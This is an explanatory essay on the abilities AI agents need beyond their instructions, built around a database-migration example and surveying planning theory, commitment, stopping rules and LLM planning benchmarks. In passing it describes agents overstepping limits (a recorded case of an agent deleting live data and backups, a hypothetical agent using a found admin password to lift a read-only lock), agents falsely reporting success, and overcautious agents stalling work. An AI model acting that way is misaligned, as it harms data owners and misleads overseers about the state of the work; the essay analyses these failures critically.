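# What AI agents need beyond their instructions: planning, judging completion, coordination and adaptation

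## What a task needs beyond its instructions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. People give agents software work, office work and research, usually in a short written request. The request almost never covers everything the work requires, so an agent can follow every instruction and still fail the task.

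For example, an online shop keeps its prices in an old database. A manager sends an agent only this message: "Move our price data to the new database and switch the shop over to it."

The agent has to do the steps in the right order. The new database needs tables before it can hold rows, and it needs the rows before the shop can read prices from it. If the agent switches the shop over first, customers will see products with no prices. The agent also has to keep a backup and avoid interrupting sales, which the manager never wrote down because both are obvious to anyone who has run a shop. Agents do get this wrong with real data. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records one that deleted live infrastructure and its backups during a server migration. After the copying, the agent has to check that all the rows arrived, since a copy can break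 off partway and leave a table that looks complete at a glance. Meanwhile, a second agent is changing the shop's code, including the part that reads prices, and if it renames a column at the wrong moment, the two agents' work will be incompatible. The new database could also turn out to be read-only. Every attempt to write would then fail, and the agent would need either another way to do the job or a good reason to stop.

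### Agents and how people test them

The *model* is the language model, which takes in text and produces text, including requests to run tools. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. In the price job, the model writes a command that copies a thousand rows, the harness runs it, and the model then reads the output. An *agent* is a model running in such a loop, using tools, seeing the results and deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same loop, which repeats until the task is done or the agent needs to check in with a person.

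Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. If a stopping rule ends the run after fifty actions and the task needs sixty, the agent fails however good the model is.

*Reasoning effort* is how much text a model produces to work through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's developer documentation lists settings from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. At low effort the model might issue the copy command straight away, while at high effort it might first work out which other programs read the price table. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) describes a broader setting that also governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how certain it has to be before it treats the task as done.

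The *specification* is everything people explicitly tell the agent about the task. It consists of the manager's message and any standing rules in the harness, such as a ban on deleting tables. The *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's messages, actions and observations during one run.

A *grader* is the program or person that decides from the final result whether the agent did the task. For the price job, it could be a script that compares the two databases row by row and then loads a few product pages. The grader has to check the databases because the agent's own report is not enough. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

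Scripts are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. A migration that sensibly puts the currency in its own column may fail a script that expects the old layout. Some questions don't suit a script, such as whether the agent's handover note would let a colleague undo the migration. For those, testers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether another agent's work is correct or complete. LLM judges can assess open-ended work, but their verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises checking them against those of human graders.

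The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that an agent solves, normally with a single attempt at each. It is a limited measure of reliability because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. An agent with a 75 percent chance of success on each attempt has only about a 42 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). A company that migrates its prices once cares about the single attempt, but if it runs the same job every week, the 42 percent is closer to the reliability it can expect.

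### Why the specification leaves things out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives reasons to think that the manager's message would have left things out even if the manager had written it carefully. The paper compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores outcomes when an AI system is trained. Even a seemingly complete contract, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out conditions that both parties assume. The farmer need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

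Economists have several explanations for such gaps, and most apply to the manager's message. People can't think of every contingency, so the manager never considered a read-only database. Writing terms down takes effort, which probably explains the missing backup. Some terms are hard to state precisely, such as how slow the shop may get before sales count as interrupted. And sometimes it makes sense to leave a question open until more is known.

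Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work even when they leave things out, because culture and law supply implied terms. A contractor would make a backup even if the client never mentioned one. An agent also needs some way to fill such gaps. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) defines this capacity as identifying, reasoning about and satisfying requirements that users expect but never state. One of its sample criteria is that the agent checks the backup status before it deletes anything.

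A longer specification helps with whatever its writer foresaw. The manager can add "make a backup first" to the instructions, but can't plan for an unforeseen event such as a hurricane. A message covering every ordinary expectation would also take longer to write than the migration takes to do.

Anthropic recommends that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, since otherwise a capable agent can fail through no fault of its own. A test of unstated requirements has to break that rule. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter try to keep such a test fair by making sure an agent can find the hidden requirement if it looks around. In the price job, for example, a note about backups might be in the company's files, or the sales log might show customers buying at all hours.

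### The five abilities

The price job calls for five abilities.

- Planning is working out which steps a goal requires and in what order, including which steps depend on others.
- Supplying unstated requirements means acting on what the requester took for granted. Sometimes that means finding out, and sometimes it means asking.
- Completion judgement is the agent's decision that the task is done, or that it can't be done, together with what it reports. It can go wrong in both directions, since an agent may stop with rows still missing or carry on fiddling with a finished database.
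- Adaptation is changing the approach when conditions turn out different from what the plan assumed, without losing sight of the goal.
- Coordination is fitting one's work to that of other agents and people: dividing it, passing on information, and not undoing what somebody else has just done.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do digital work, also divides capabilities into five groups, but it combines planning with coordination and verification with replanning, and treats perception, reasoning and execution as separate groups. It describes the groups as a cycle because the result of a check can send the agent back to any earlier point. How the groups depend on one another matters more than exactly where they are divided.

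An agent can judge completion more easily when its plan includes a test of success. If the plan is only to "copy the prices", the agent can't tell whether it has finished when the copy command ends. If the plan is to copy the prices until both databases hold the same rows, the agent can judge completion mostly by comparing the rows. Unstated requirements that the agent misses when planning will also be missing from its final check. An agent that never realised that sales must continue won't check them, and it will report success in good faith even if the checkout is down.

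Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages of an action that an agent can easily confuse when checking its work. The action is attempted when the agent sends the command to write a row, and the call is accepted when the database acknowledges it. The effect is committed when the row is in the table, and verified when the agent has compared that row with what the task required. An agent that treats an acknowledgement as a verified effect will sometimes report a migration that never happened. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an unacknowledged write failed. If the connection drops and it repeats the copy without checking the table, the shop may end up with every price twice.

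Adaptation also depends on the plan. When the new database proves to be read-only, an agent with a record of which steps depend on which can tell that creating the tables, copying the rows and switching the shop over are all blocked, while the backup and the list of programs that read prices are still valid. Without that record, it has to start again or guess. Adaptation also requires a sense of what nobody wrote down, and a resourceful agent can do the most damage when it lacks one. The agent may find an administrator's password in a configuration file and lift the restriction itself, which would let it copy the rows. But someone may have made the database read-only deliberately, to protect data already there, and the manager's message doesn't give the agent permission to overrule them, so the right adaptation is quite possibly to stop and ask.

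When a second agent is involved, the point at which a task is complete can change. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends on delivery from work that stays open until other people have done their part or later events have happened. If the agent working on the checkout code still has to point it at the new price table, the job isn't finished when the last row is copied. The shop could stay broken even though each agent correctly reports that its own share is finished.

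### Ability and disposition

Suppose the agent copies 30,000 of 50,000 rows, stops, and hands the job back to the manager. The table looks the same whether the agent couldn't work out how to copy the rest or could have, but stopped because its training had made it cautious about touching live data.

An agent's ability is what it can do, and its disposition is what it tends to do. Researchers also call these "capability" and "propensity". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which having a capability to do something means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried". So when an agent fails without trying, the failure shows little about its ability.

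Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the contrast into mathematics. For an ability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here θ is the agent's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At θ = b the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

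$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Now θ is the strength of a disposition, such as caution, and A is a constant that scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between the lower limit b<sub>l</sub> and the upper limit b<sub>u</sub>. In the price job, an agent with too little caution overrides the read-only setting, and one with too much asks the manager to approve every row. An ability behaves like a disposition with no upper limit, because the second curve drops out as b<sub>u</sub> goes to infinity, which leaves the formula for ability.

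Developers shape dispositions deliberately. Anthropic describes training that puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards pausing over assuming, but acknowledges that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness. Effort settings also affect disposition by changing how much checking the model does before it treats the job as done. When an agent gets something wrong, Anthropic advises users to choose a more capable model if the agent lacked knowledge, or a higher effort level if it put in too little effort.

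That advice also suggests an experiment in which someone raises the effort or tells the agent plainly to continue. If the agent then copies the remaining rows, it had the ability all along, but if it stops again, it may lack the ability or have a tendency that the new instruction didn't change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead use questions so easy that ability shouldn't limit a model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and the habit of answering as an expert when one isn't.

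Real cases can be harder to classify as a matter of disposition or ability. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in at once. The engineers called this "context anxiety" and changed the harness to work around it. The behaviour was gone when they used a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness. Stopping early looks like a disposition, because the model still had room to continue. But the comparison doesn't establish this, because the two models may well have differed in ability too, for instance in how well they could tell how much work remained.

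*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, separates whether a model chooses to stop early from how accurately it judges the work remaining. It calls both abilities, although the choice to stop sounds more like a disposition. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) place agents in simulated homes and score separately whether the agent achieved the goal, such as switching on a lamp, and whether it correctly reported the outcome. They don't claim that a failure on their test identifies a unique internal cause. An agent that wrongly reports success may have misread the room, or it may report success by default.

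### The kinds of evidence

Formal accounts of goals, plans and stopping come first. They can establish what good planning would require, but not what any existing agent does. Controlled tests of one ability at a time come next. Planning problems that state every rule can show whether an agent can put steps in a workable order. Tests that withhold a requirement can show whether it notices what people take for granted, and whether it asks when it should. Comparing the agent's final report with the actual state can show whether it judges completion correctly, including how often it falsely reports success. Running the same task before and after a change in the environment can show how much the change reduces performance. Giving the same work to one agent and then to several can show how much performance is lost by sharing it.

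Benchmarks of whole jobs can show how often agents get realistic work done. Close reading of the trajectories can suggest why agents fail, but the cause is often debatable because the jobs require all five abilities at once. Case reports can prove that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. Records of use can show what people hand to agents and when they step in, but the quality of the work is usually not graded. Experiments that train or equip agents differently can show whether a particular change improves them, which is the most direct test of any explanation for why they failed before.

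## Theories of planning, commitment and stopping

### Planning as search

Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state of the world to one in which the goal holds. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes STRIPS, a program that did this for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The paper's simplest example is fetching a box from the next room. The institute worked on the robot, nicknamed Shakey, from 1966 to 1972, according to *Shakey the Robot*.

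STRIPS holds the state of the world as a list of statements: the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and door 1 connects the two rooms. The goal is also a statement, that some box is in room 1. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the statements it adds to or deletes from the list. To go through a door, the robot must be in one of the two rooms the door connects. Going through deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. To push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and pushing it changes both their locations. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true, where each action's preconditions hold when the robot performs it.

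STRIPS works backwards from the goal, which here is to have a box in room 1. No box is there yet, so the program searches for an action that would change that and selects pushing the box through a door. The robot must be in room 2 with the box to do this, and it isn't, so getting to room 2 becomes a subgoal. Going through door 1 would achieve it, and the preconditions for that action already hold. The finished plan is to go through door 1 and push the box back through it.

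In this example, one action helps at each point. Usually several might help, and STRIPS then has to explore what would follow from each. With ten possible actions at every step, there are ten billion ten-step sequences, so a planner needs a good way to choose which to try first. Researchers now often write such problems in PDDL, a standard language that, like STRIPS, describes actions by their preconditions and effects.

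### Checking a plan while carrying it out

A robot with a correct plan can still fail because its wheels slip, its camera gives a wrong reading or someone shuts a door. Fikes and colleagues note that many of these problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but rejected that as too inefficient. Their program PLANEX keeps the original plan and checks which part of it still applies.

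For this, PLANEX needs to know what must be true at each point for the remaining steps to reach the goal. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, calls such a set of statements a kernel and computes the kernels from the end of the plan backwards. For a plan with *n* actions,

$$K_{n+1} = G, \qquad K_i = \text{Pre}(a_i)\,\cup\,\big(K_{i+1}\setminus \text{Add}(a_i)\big)$$

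Here G is the set of statements that make up the goal, Pre(aᵢ) is the set of preconditions of the i-th action, and Add(aᵢ) is the set of statements which that action adds. So each kernel contains what the next action needs, plus whatever the later steps need that this action won't supply. For the price job, with a backup as part of the goal, the kernels would look like this:

| Next step | What must already be true |
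|---|---|
| 1. Back up the old database | The old database is readable and the new one accepts writes |
| 2. Create the tables | The same, and the backup exists |
| 3. Copy the rows | The same, and the tables exist |
| 4. Switch the shop over | All the rows are in the new database, and the backup exists |
| None, the job is done | All the rows are in the new database, the backup exists, and the shop reads from the new database |

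PLANEX starts at the bottom of such a table and stops if the last line holds. Otherwise it moves up until it finds a line that holds, performs that step, and starts again from the bottom. If no line holds, it calls for a new plan. Suppose the copy stops after 30,000 of 50,000 rows. The bottom two lines fail because rows are missing, but the third line holds, so the agent copies again. If a colleague has meanwhile copied everything, the fourth line holds and the agent goes straight to the switch. If the new database is read-only, no line holds and the agent replans.

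Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together but its model of the world has several errors. Two of the boxes are already side by side, but the model has one of them in the wrong place. The model also omits another box that stands in the robot's path, and it shows the door to the third box's room as open when it is shut. The robot sets off for the first box, bumps into the unknown one, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to its model and tries again. When it reaches the first box's expected location and touches nothing, it takes another picture and corrects the location. The model now shows the first two boxes together, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together and sends the robot to the door. Since the door is shut, no kernel holds. STRIPS then searches for a way to make any one of the kernels true, and finds a route through another room that brings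 the robot and the third box to the point just before the last push. The original plan can resume from there.

The 1972 version also replaces particular objects in a plan with variables, as far as the plan allows. If the robot is supposed to push a certain box under a window but finds another box already there, it can use that one and continue the plan. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a recent blog post that borrows the paper's title, reports that this idea and the backwards reasoning can still beat the state of the art in planning.

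However, PLANEX tests its kernels against the robot's stored model, so an error in that model can make the robot stop at the wrong time. In Fikes's example, the faulty model would have made the robot do unnecessary work. If the model had wrongly shown all three boxes together, the robot would have stopped immediately without doing anything. An agent that mistakes an acknowledgement for a finished copy would likewise stop too early.

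### Commitment and reconsideration

PLANEX sticks to its plan because planning takes a lot of time. The philosopher Michael Bratman based an account of intention partly on the same fact about people. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out that a real agent, unlike an idealised one, needs time to work out which course of action has the highest expected utility. The longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions it is reasoning from.

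For Bratman, an intention differs from a desire because it settles what a person is going to do. Someone can want both to finish a report tonight and to go to the cinema, without acting on either desire. Once she intends to finish the report, she stops weighing what to do that evening and starts working out how to get it done. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes Bratman's intentions as partial plans that the agent is committed to carrying out.

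*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) describes what such a commitment does. It gives the agent the problem of how to achieve what it intends. It also rules out conflicting intentions, so an agent that intends to copy prices from the old database tonight can't also intend to shut that database down this afternoon. The agent also tracks whether its attempts succeed, so after a failure it is disposed to try again as long as it still thinks success is possible.

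Committing to a plan reduces how much an agent has to deliberate, but an agent that never reconsiders will carry on with a plan that has stopped making sense. To study this trade-off, Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated robot and a world that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks and acts (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990). An experimenter can vary both the world and how the robot deliberates. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of deliberating to depend largely on the environment.

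*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which rarely reconsider a plan once they have started it, with cautious agents, which reconsider often. The experiments used a simplified Tileworld, where a robot scores by reaching holes on a grid before they vanish. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time re-examining plans that were still good. When the world changed rapidly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

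A made-up example shows why the ranking reverses. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and each reconsideration takes as long as one step. A bold agent arrives after ten units of time, and a cautious agent, which reconsiders after every step, arrives after about twenty. If holes last for thousands of units, the bold agent scores nearly twice as often. But if this hole vanishes after two units, the bold agent keeps walking for another eight units to an empty square, while the cautious agent turns away almost at once. If reconsidering took no time, the cautious agent would lose nothing by doing it constantly.

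The simulated agents were simple programs with one kind of reward, so the experiments don't establish how often an agent built on a language model should reconsider its plan. The same trade-off still applies, however. In the price job, an agent that has the database to itself can copy fifty batches of rows without rethinking the plan, but if a second agent is renaming columns, the first should check the table again before each batch.

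### When an agent may drop a goal

An agent that reconsiders also needs a standard for giving up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, published in 1990, define commitment by the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They call a goal of this kind a persistent goal. The agent believes that the goal hasn't been achieved yet, wants it to be achieved at some point, and goes on wanting this until it believes that the goal is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write the definition in logical notation:

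$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PGOAL}(x,p,q) \;=\;& \text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\;\wedge\;\text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\\
&\wedge\;\text{UNTIL}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\;\;\text{GOAL}(x,\Diamond p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In this formula, x is the agent, p is the goal and q is the reason for having it. BEL means "believes" and GOAL means "has as a goal". The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", ◇ "at some point" and □ "from now on". UNTIL means that its second part stays true until its first part becomes true. In the price job, p is that the shop runs on the new database, and q might be that the company is leaving its old supplier. If the company renews the old contract, the agent may drop the migration even though it is neither finished nor impossible. Without q, only success or impossibility ends the commitment, and Levesque and colleagues call such a commitment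 fanatical.

On this definition, judging completion is part of having a goal. Suppose an agent stops after 30,000 rows because its last command has finished, and it has no belief about whether all the prices have moved. That agent was never committed to moving them in Cohen and Levesque's sense. This is one form of *premature stopping*, which means ending the work while required parts remain.

However, an agent can also follow the definition and still stop too early or work too long, because the definition requires only a belief. If the agent wrongly believes that all the rows have arrived, it may drop the goal and report that the task is done. This is a *false success*, a report of completion that the actual state contradicts. If all the rows have arrived but the agent hasn't noticed, it will keep working, which is a *missed stop*. The definition sets no standard for how good the evidence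 for the belief must be.

Creel and colleagues set out an objection by Singh that Cohen and Levesque's original theory implies some agents' goals will come true even if the agents never act on them. The theory assumes that no agent persists forever, so every agent eventually drops its goal. If an agent never comes to believe that its goal is impossible, it can drop the goal only by believing it achieved. If the agent is also always right when it believes this, the goal must come true, however improbable it was. To block this conclusion, Creel and colleagues add an assumption that a committed agent doesn't put off acting forever. Unless it comes to believe the goal impossible, it must eventually settle on an action that it expects to achieve the goal.

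Singh also showed that an agent in the original theory can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it can't have a persistent goal of having done what it has just done. Creel and colleagues answer that agents intend actions for their outcomes. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice wants a deeper cut from the second swing, and an agent that runs the copy command fifty times wants a different thousand rows to arrive each time.

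### How much checking is enough

An agent can become surer that it has finished by checking its work, but checks take time and money. It makes sense to keep checking only while the next check is likely to save more than it takes.

Suppose an agent's work is right 70 percent of the time. A check costs 5 and finds an existing error 80 percent of the time, while an uncaught error costs 100. Out of 100 such jobs, 30 contain an error. A first check finds 24 of those errors, which saves 2,400, or 24 per job, well above the check's cost of 5.

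The other 76 jobs pass the check, but 6 of them still contain an error, so the chance of an error in a job that has passed is 6/76, or about 7.9 percent. A second check has an expected value of 0.079 × 0.8 × 100, or about 6.3, and is still worth running. It finds 4.8 of the 6 errors on average, leaving 1.2 among the 71.2 jobs that pass again. The chance of an error is now about 1.7 percent and the expected value of a third check is only about 1.3, so the agent should stop after the second.

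| Checks passed so far | Chance that an error remains | Value of the next check | Cost of the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24 | 5 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 6.3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.3 | 5 |

An agent that never checks has an average loss of 30 per job, counting both checks and uncaught errors. Allowing one check reduces the loss to 11 and allowing two reduces it to 10, but allowing three raises it to 12.6. The first check provides most of the benefit, and the second adds little.

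The calculation assumes that repairing an error is free and leaves the work correct, that checks never raise false alarms, and that checks are independent, so a second check has the same 80 percent chance of finding an error the first one missed. The answer can change if any of these assumptions is false. For example, if each check also flags 5 percent of correct jobs and the agent wastes 40 on each false alarm, the second check is worth only about 4.8, which is less than it costs.

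The most important property of a second check is its independence from the first. If the agent copied a price into the wrong currency, counting the rows in both databases will miss the error, and so will counting them again. A second check that misses the same errors as the first finds none of the 6 that remain and still costs 5. The chance of an error stays at 7.9 percent however often the agent repeats the count. Loading some product pages and comparing the prices could find the error. A review by another copy of the same model may help less than the agent expects, since both copies may overlook the same things.

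The agent also has to estimate how likely its work is to be right. With these numbers, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 6.25 percent, so an agent that is 95 percent sure of its work will skip even the first check. If it is actually right only 70 percent of the time, it will cost 30 per job when it could have cost 10. Its stopping rule is sound, but it needs a better estimate of its own reliability.

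### Goals that agents share

When several agents share a goal, one of them can be entitled to stop while the others still depend on it. Levesque and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers, A and B. B doesn't know the way home, so A agrees to lead until B does. Suppose each intends only to do his part for as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has a good reason to drop the goal and can speed away, leaving B puzzled. If B recognises a street, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. Even if both drivers are considerate, each has to guess what the other's behaviour means. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

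One possible repair is to treat the pair as a single agent that keeps its goal until both members mutually believe that it is achieved or impossible. Mutual belief means that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. But if A alone finds out that the goal is impossible, A has to give it up, since a rational agent doesn't pursue what it believes to be impossible. The pair still has to keep the goal, because the belief isn't yet mutual.

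Levesque and colleagues solve this by requiring each partner to have only a *weak goal*. An agent has a weak goal if it still wants to achieve p, or if it believes that p is achieved or impossible and wants both partners to know this. In a joint persistent goal, the partners start with a mutual belief that p is not yet true and that both want it. Each then keeps a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

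Levesque and colleagues prove from this definition that an agent which privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible gains a new commitment to make this known to its partner. In the price job, an agent that finds the new database read-only may be right to stop copying. If it shares the migration with the agent rewriting the checkout code, it must also tell that agent, which would otherwise keep adapting the shop to a table that will never contain prices. The duty also applies to success. Levesque and colleagues remark that to satisfy a contract, a party must reach the agreed goal and also be prepared to show the other party that it has done so. They think this is why contracts normally name concrete deliverables.

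Under the theory, an agent should also keep working when it only suspects that its partner has given up. This can waste effort, but the agent can rely on its partner to tell it if the goal is futile. If both stopped at the first doubt, misunderstandings would end the joint work. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves end up with a result that is bad for both.

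Levesque and colleagues assume that partners can always establish mutual belief, and that an agent never changes its mind once it has concluded that a goal is impossible. These assumptions are harder to meet in practice. Software agents may, for example, lose messages or run out of steps before sending them. The theory also provides no way to prevent or detect deception, and if one partner has any suspicion about the other's aims, there is no joint commitment to begin with. Tests of coordination can show whether coding agents keep their promises to one another.

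### What the goal leaves out

Each of these theories starts from a goal already written down. That goal will always be incomplete, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from contracts. Even if only twenty yes-or-no conditions mattered to the price job, they could combine in more than a million ways, and the manager would still have to know which twenty they were.

The action descriptions also have gaps. In the box-fetching example, the preconditions for going through a door omit the requirement that the door be open. Fikes's earlier version includes that requirement, but it doesn't require the doorway to be clear of boxes. PLANEX can often recover from such omissions because it checks the results and replans when a step fails.

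Conditions missing from the goal are harder to recover from, because nothing fails when the agent violates them. A planner treats lifting the read-only restriction with an administrator's password as a short, valid plan, because it makes one of the kernels true again. Commitment makes this worse, because an agent with a persistent goal keeps it as long as it believes success is possible, whereas an agent that gives up easily would have left the restriction alone.

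The manager may do better to tell the agent why the company wants the migration than to keep adding bans. If the reason is to keep sales running after the old supplier shuts down, the agent can infer that closing the shop for a day to finish the job would defeat the purpose. It may still have to ask about the read-only setting. Deciding whether a question is worth the interruption takes the same sort of calculation as deciding whether a check is worth doing.

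Cohen and Levesque offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Levesque and colleagues leave open how to apply their account of joint goals in computer systems. PLANEX looks for a part of the plan that still applies because its programmers wrote a loop to do this. A language model's habits come from training, so it may learn to do something similar, or it may learn to write a sensible plan and then ignore it. A definition of commitment cannot show which it has learned. Applying the stopping rule also requires measuring how often the model's work is right and how many of its own errors it finds.

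## Tests of planning on fully specified problems

In some planning problems, the solver is given the goal, every possible action and the whole starting state. It only has to find a workable sequence of actions, so these problems test planning more or less separately from the other four abilities.

### A delivery task in PDDL

PDDL divides a problem between two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects and gives the starting state and the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate the language with a truck that has to deliver a package to London. In a version of their example, the domain file describes driving like this:

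```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables. A truck can drive between two cities if it is in the first and a road connects them. Afterwards it is in the second city and no longer in the first. Loading and unloading have similar definitions, and both require the truck to be in the right city. The task file adds the particulars:

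```
(:objects truck1 - truck  parcel1 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at parcel1 paris) (connected paris london))
(:goal (at parcel1 london))
```

This plan solves the task:

```
(load parcel1 truck1 paris)
(drive truck1 paris london)
(unload parcel1 truck1 london)
```

A program called a validator can check any plan by stepping through it. It tests each action's preconditions, applies the action's effects, and checks at the end whether the goal holds. If a plan's first step is to drive to London and its second is to load the parcel in Paris, the validator rejects the plan at the second step. It doesn't compare the plan with a reference answer, so a roundabout plan passes if it works.

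Testers can also make the problems as hard as they like by adding trucks, cities and parcels, and they can generate new tasks that no model saw in training. They can also replace names such as "drive" and "truck" with random strings. The task stays exactly as hard for a classical planner, a search program in the tradition of STRIPS, because it treats names as labels, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about trucks.

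### The claim that language models cannot plan

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made the best-known case against language models' ability to plan. Much of their evidence comes from Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one uncovered block at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they gave such problems to two versions of GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open model. All three did poorly, though no problem had more than five blocks and most needed eight steps or fewer. The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), also includes easier tests, such as coping with a reworded goal. GPT-4 did best on those but fell short on most of the other Blocksworld tests.

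Their explanation was that language models rely on "approximate retrieval". Training text contains many solved Blocksworld problems, so a model can produce a plausible-looking plan by recalling a similar one and adjusting it, without working out what each action does. The strongest argument for this comes from Mystery Blocksworld, a version in PlanBench that keeps the problems the same but changes the vocabulary. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that ordinary language models did far better on plain Blocksworld than on the Mystery version, where their results had been uniformly poor since the benchmark came out. If the models had been working from the stated rules, the new names should have mattered much less.

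People would probably also do worse with scrambled names, so a lower score doesn't by itself prove that a model is relying only on memory. But if a model can plan, it's hard to explain why it would fail almost completely on problems with a handful of blocks. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues concluded, reasonably for the models available at the time, that language models could help a planning system, for instance by suggesting where to search, but couldn't produce correct plans on their own.

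### What overturned the claim

Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the domain file, the task file, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked whether the plan worked. For comparison, three strong classical planners had 30 minutes per task.

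Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 and had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a widely used classical planner, solved 204.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
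| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (an elevator and its passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
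| Transport (vehicles delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The lead of 11 tasks is too small to show which planner is better. In Transport, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones. Scrambling only removes information, so that difference is probably chance, and a few differences like it could erase the lead. Someone who picked the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. Whichever planner is better, a language model solving 245 hard tasks refutes the old claim that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems.

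GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 with ordinary names and none with scrambled ones. GPT-5 came out only four months later, and Corrêa and colleagues think its training on problems that require reasoning likely explains the improvement.

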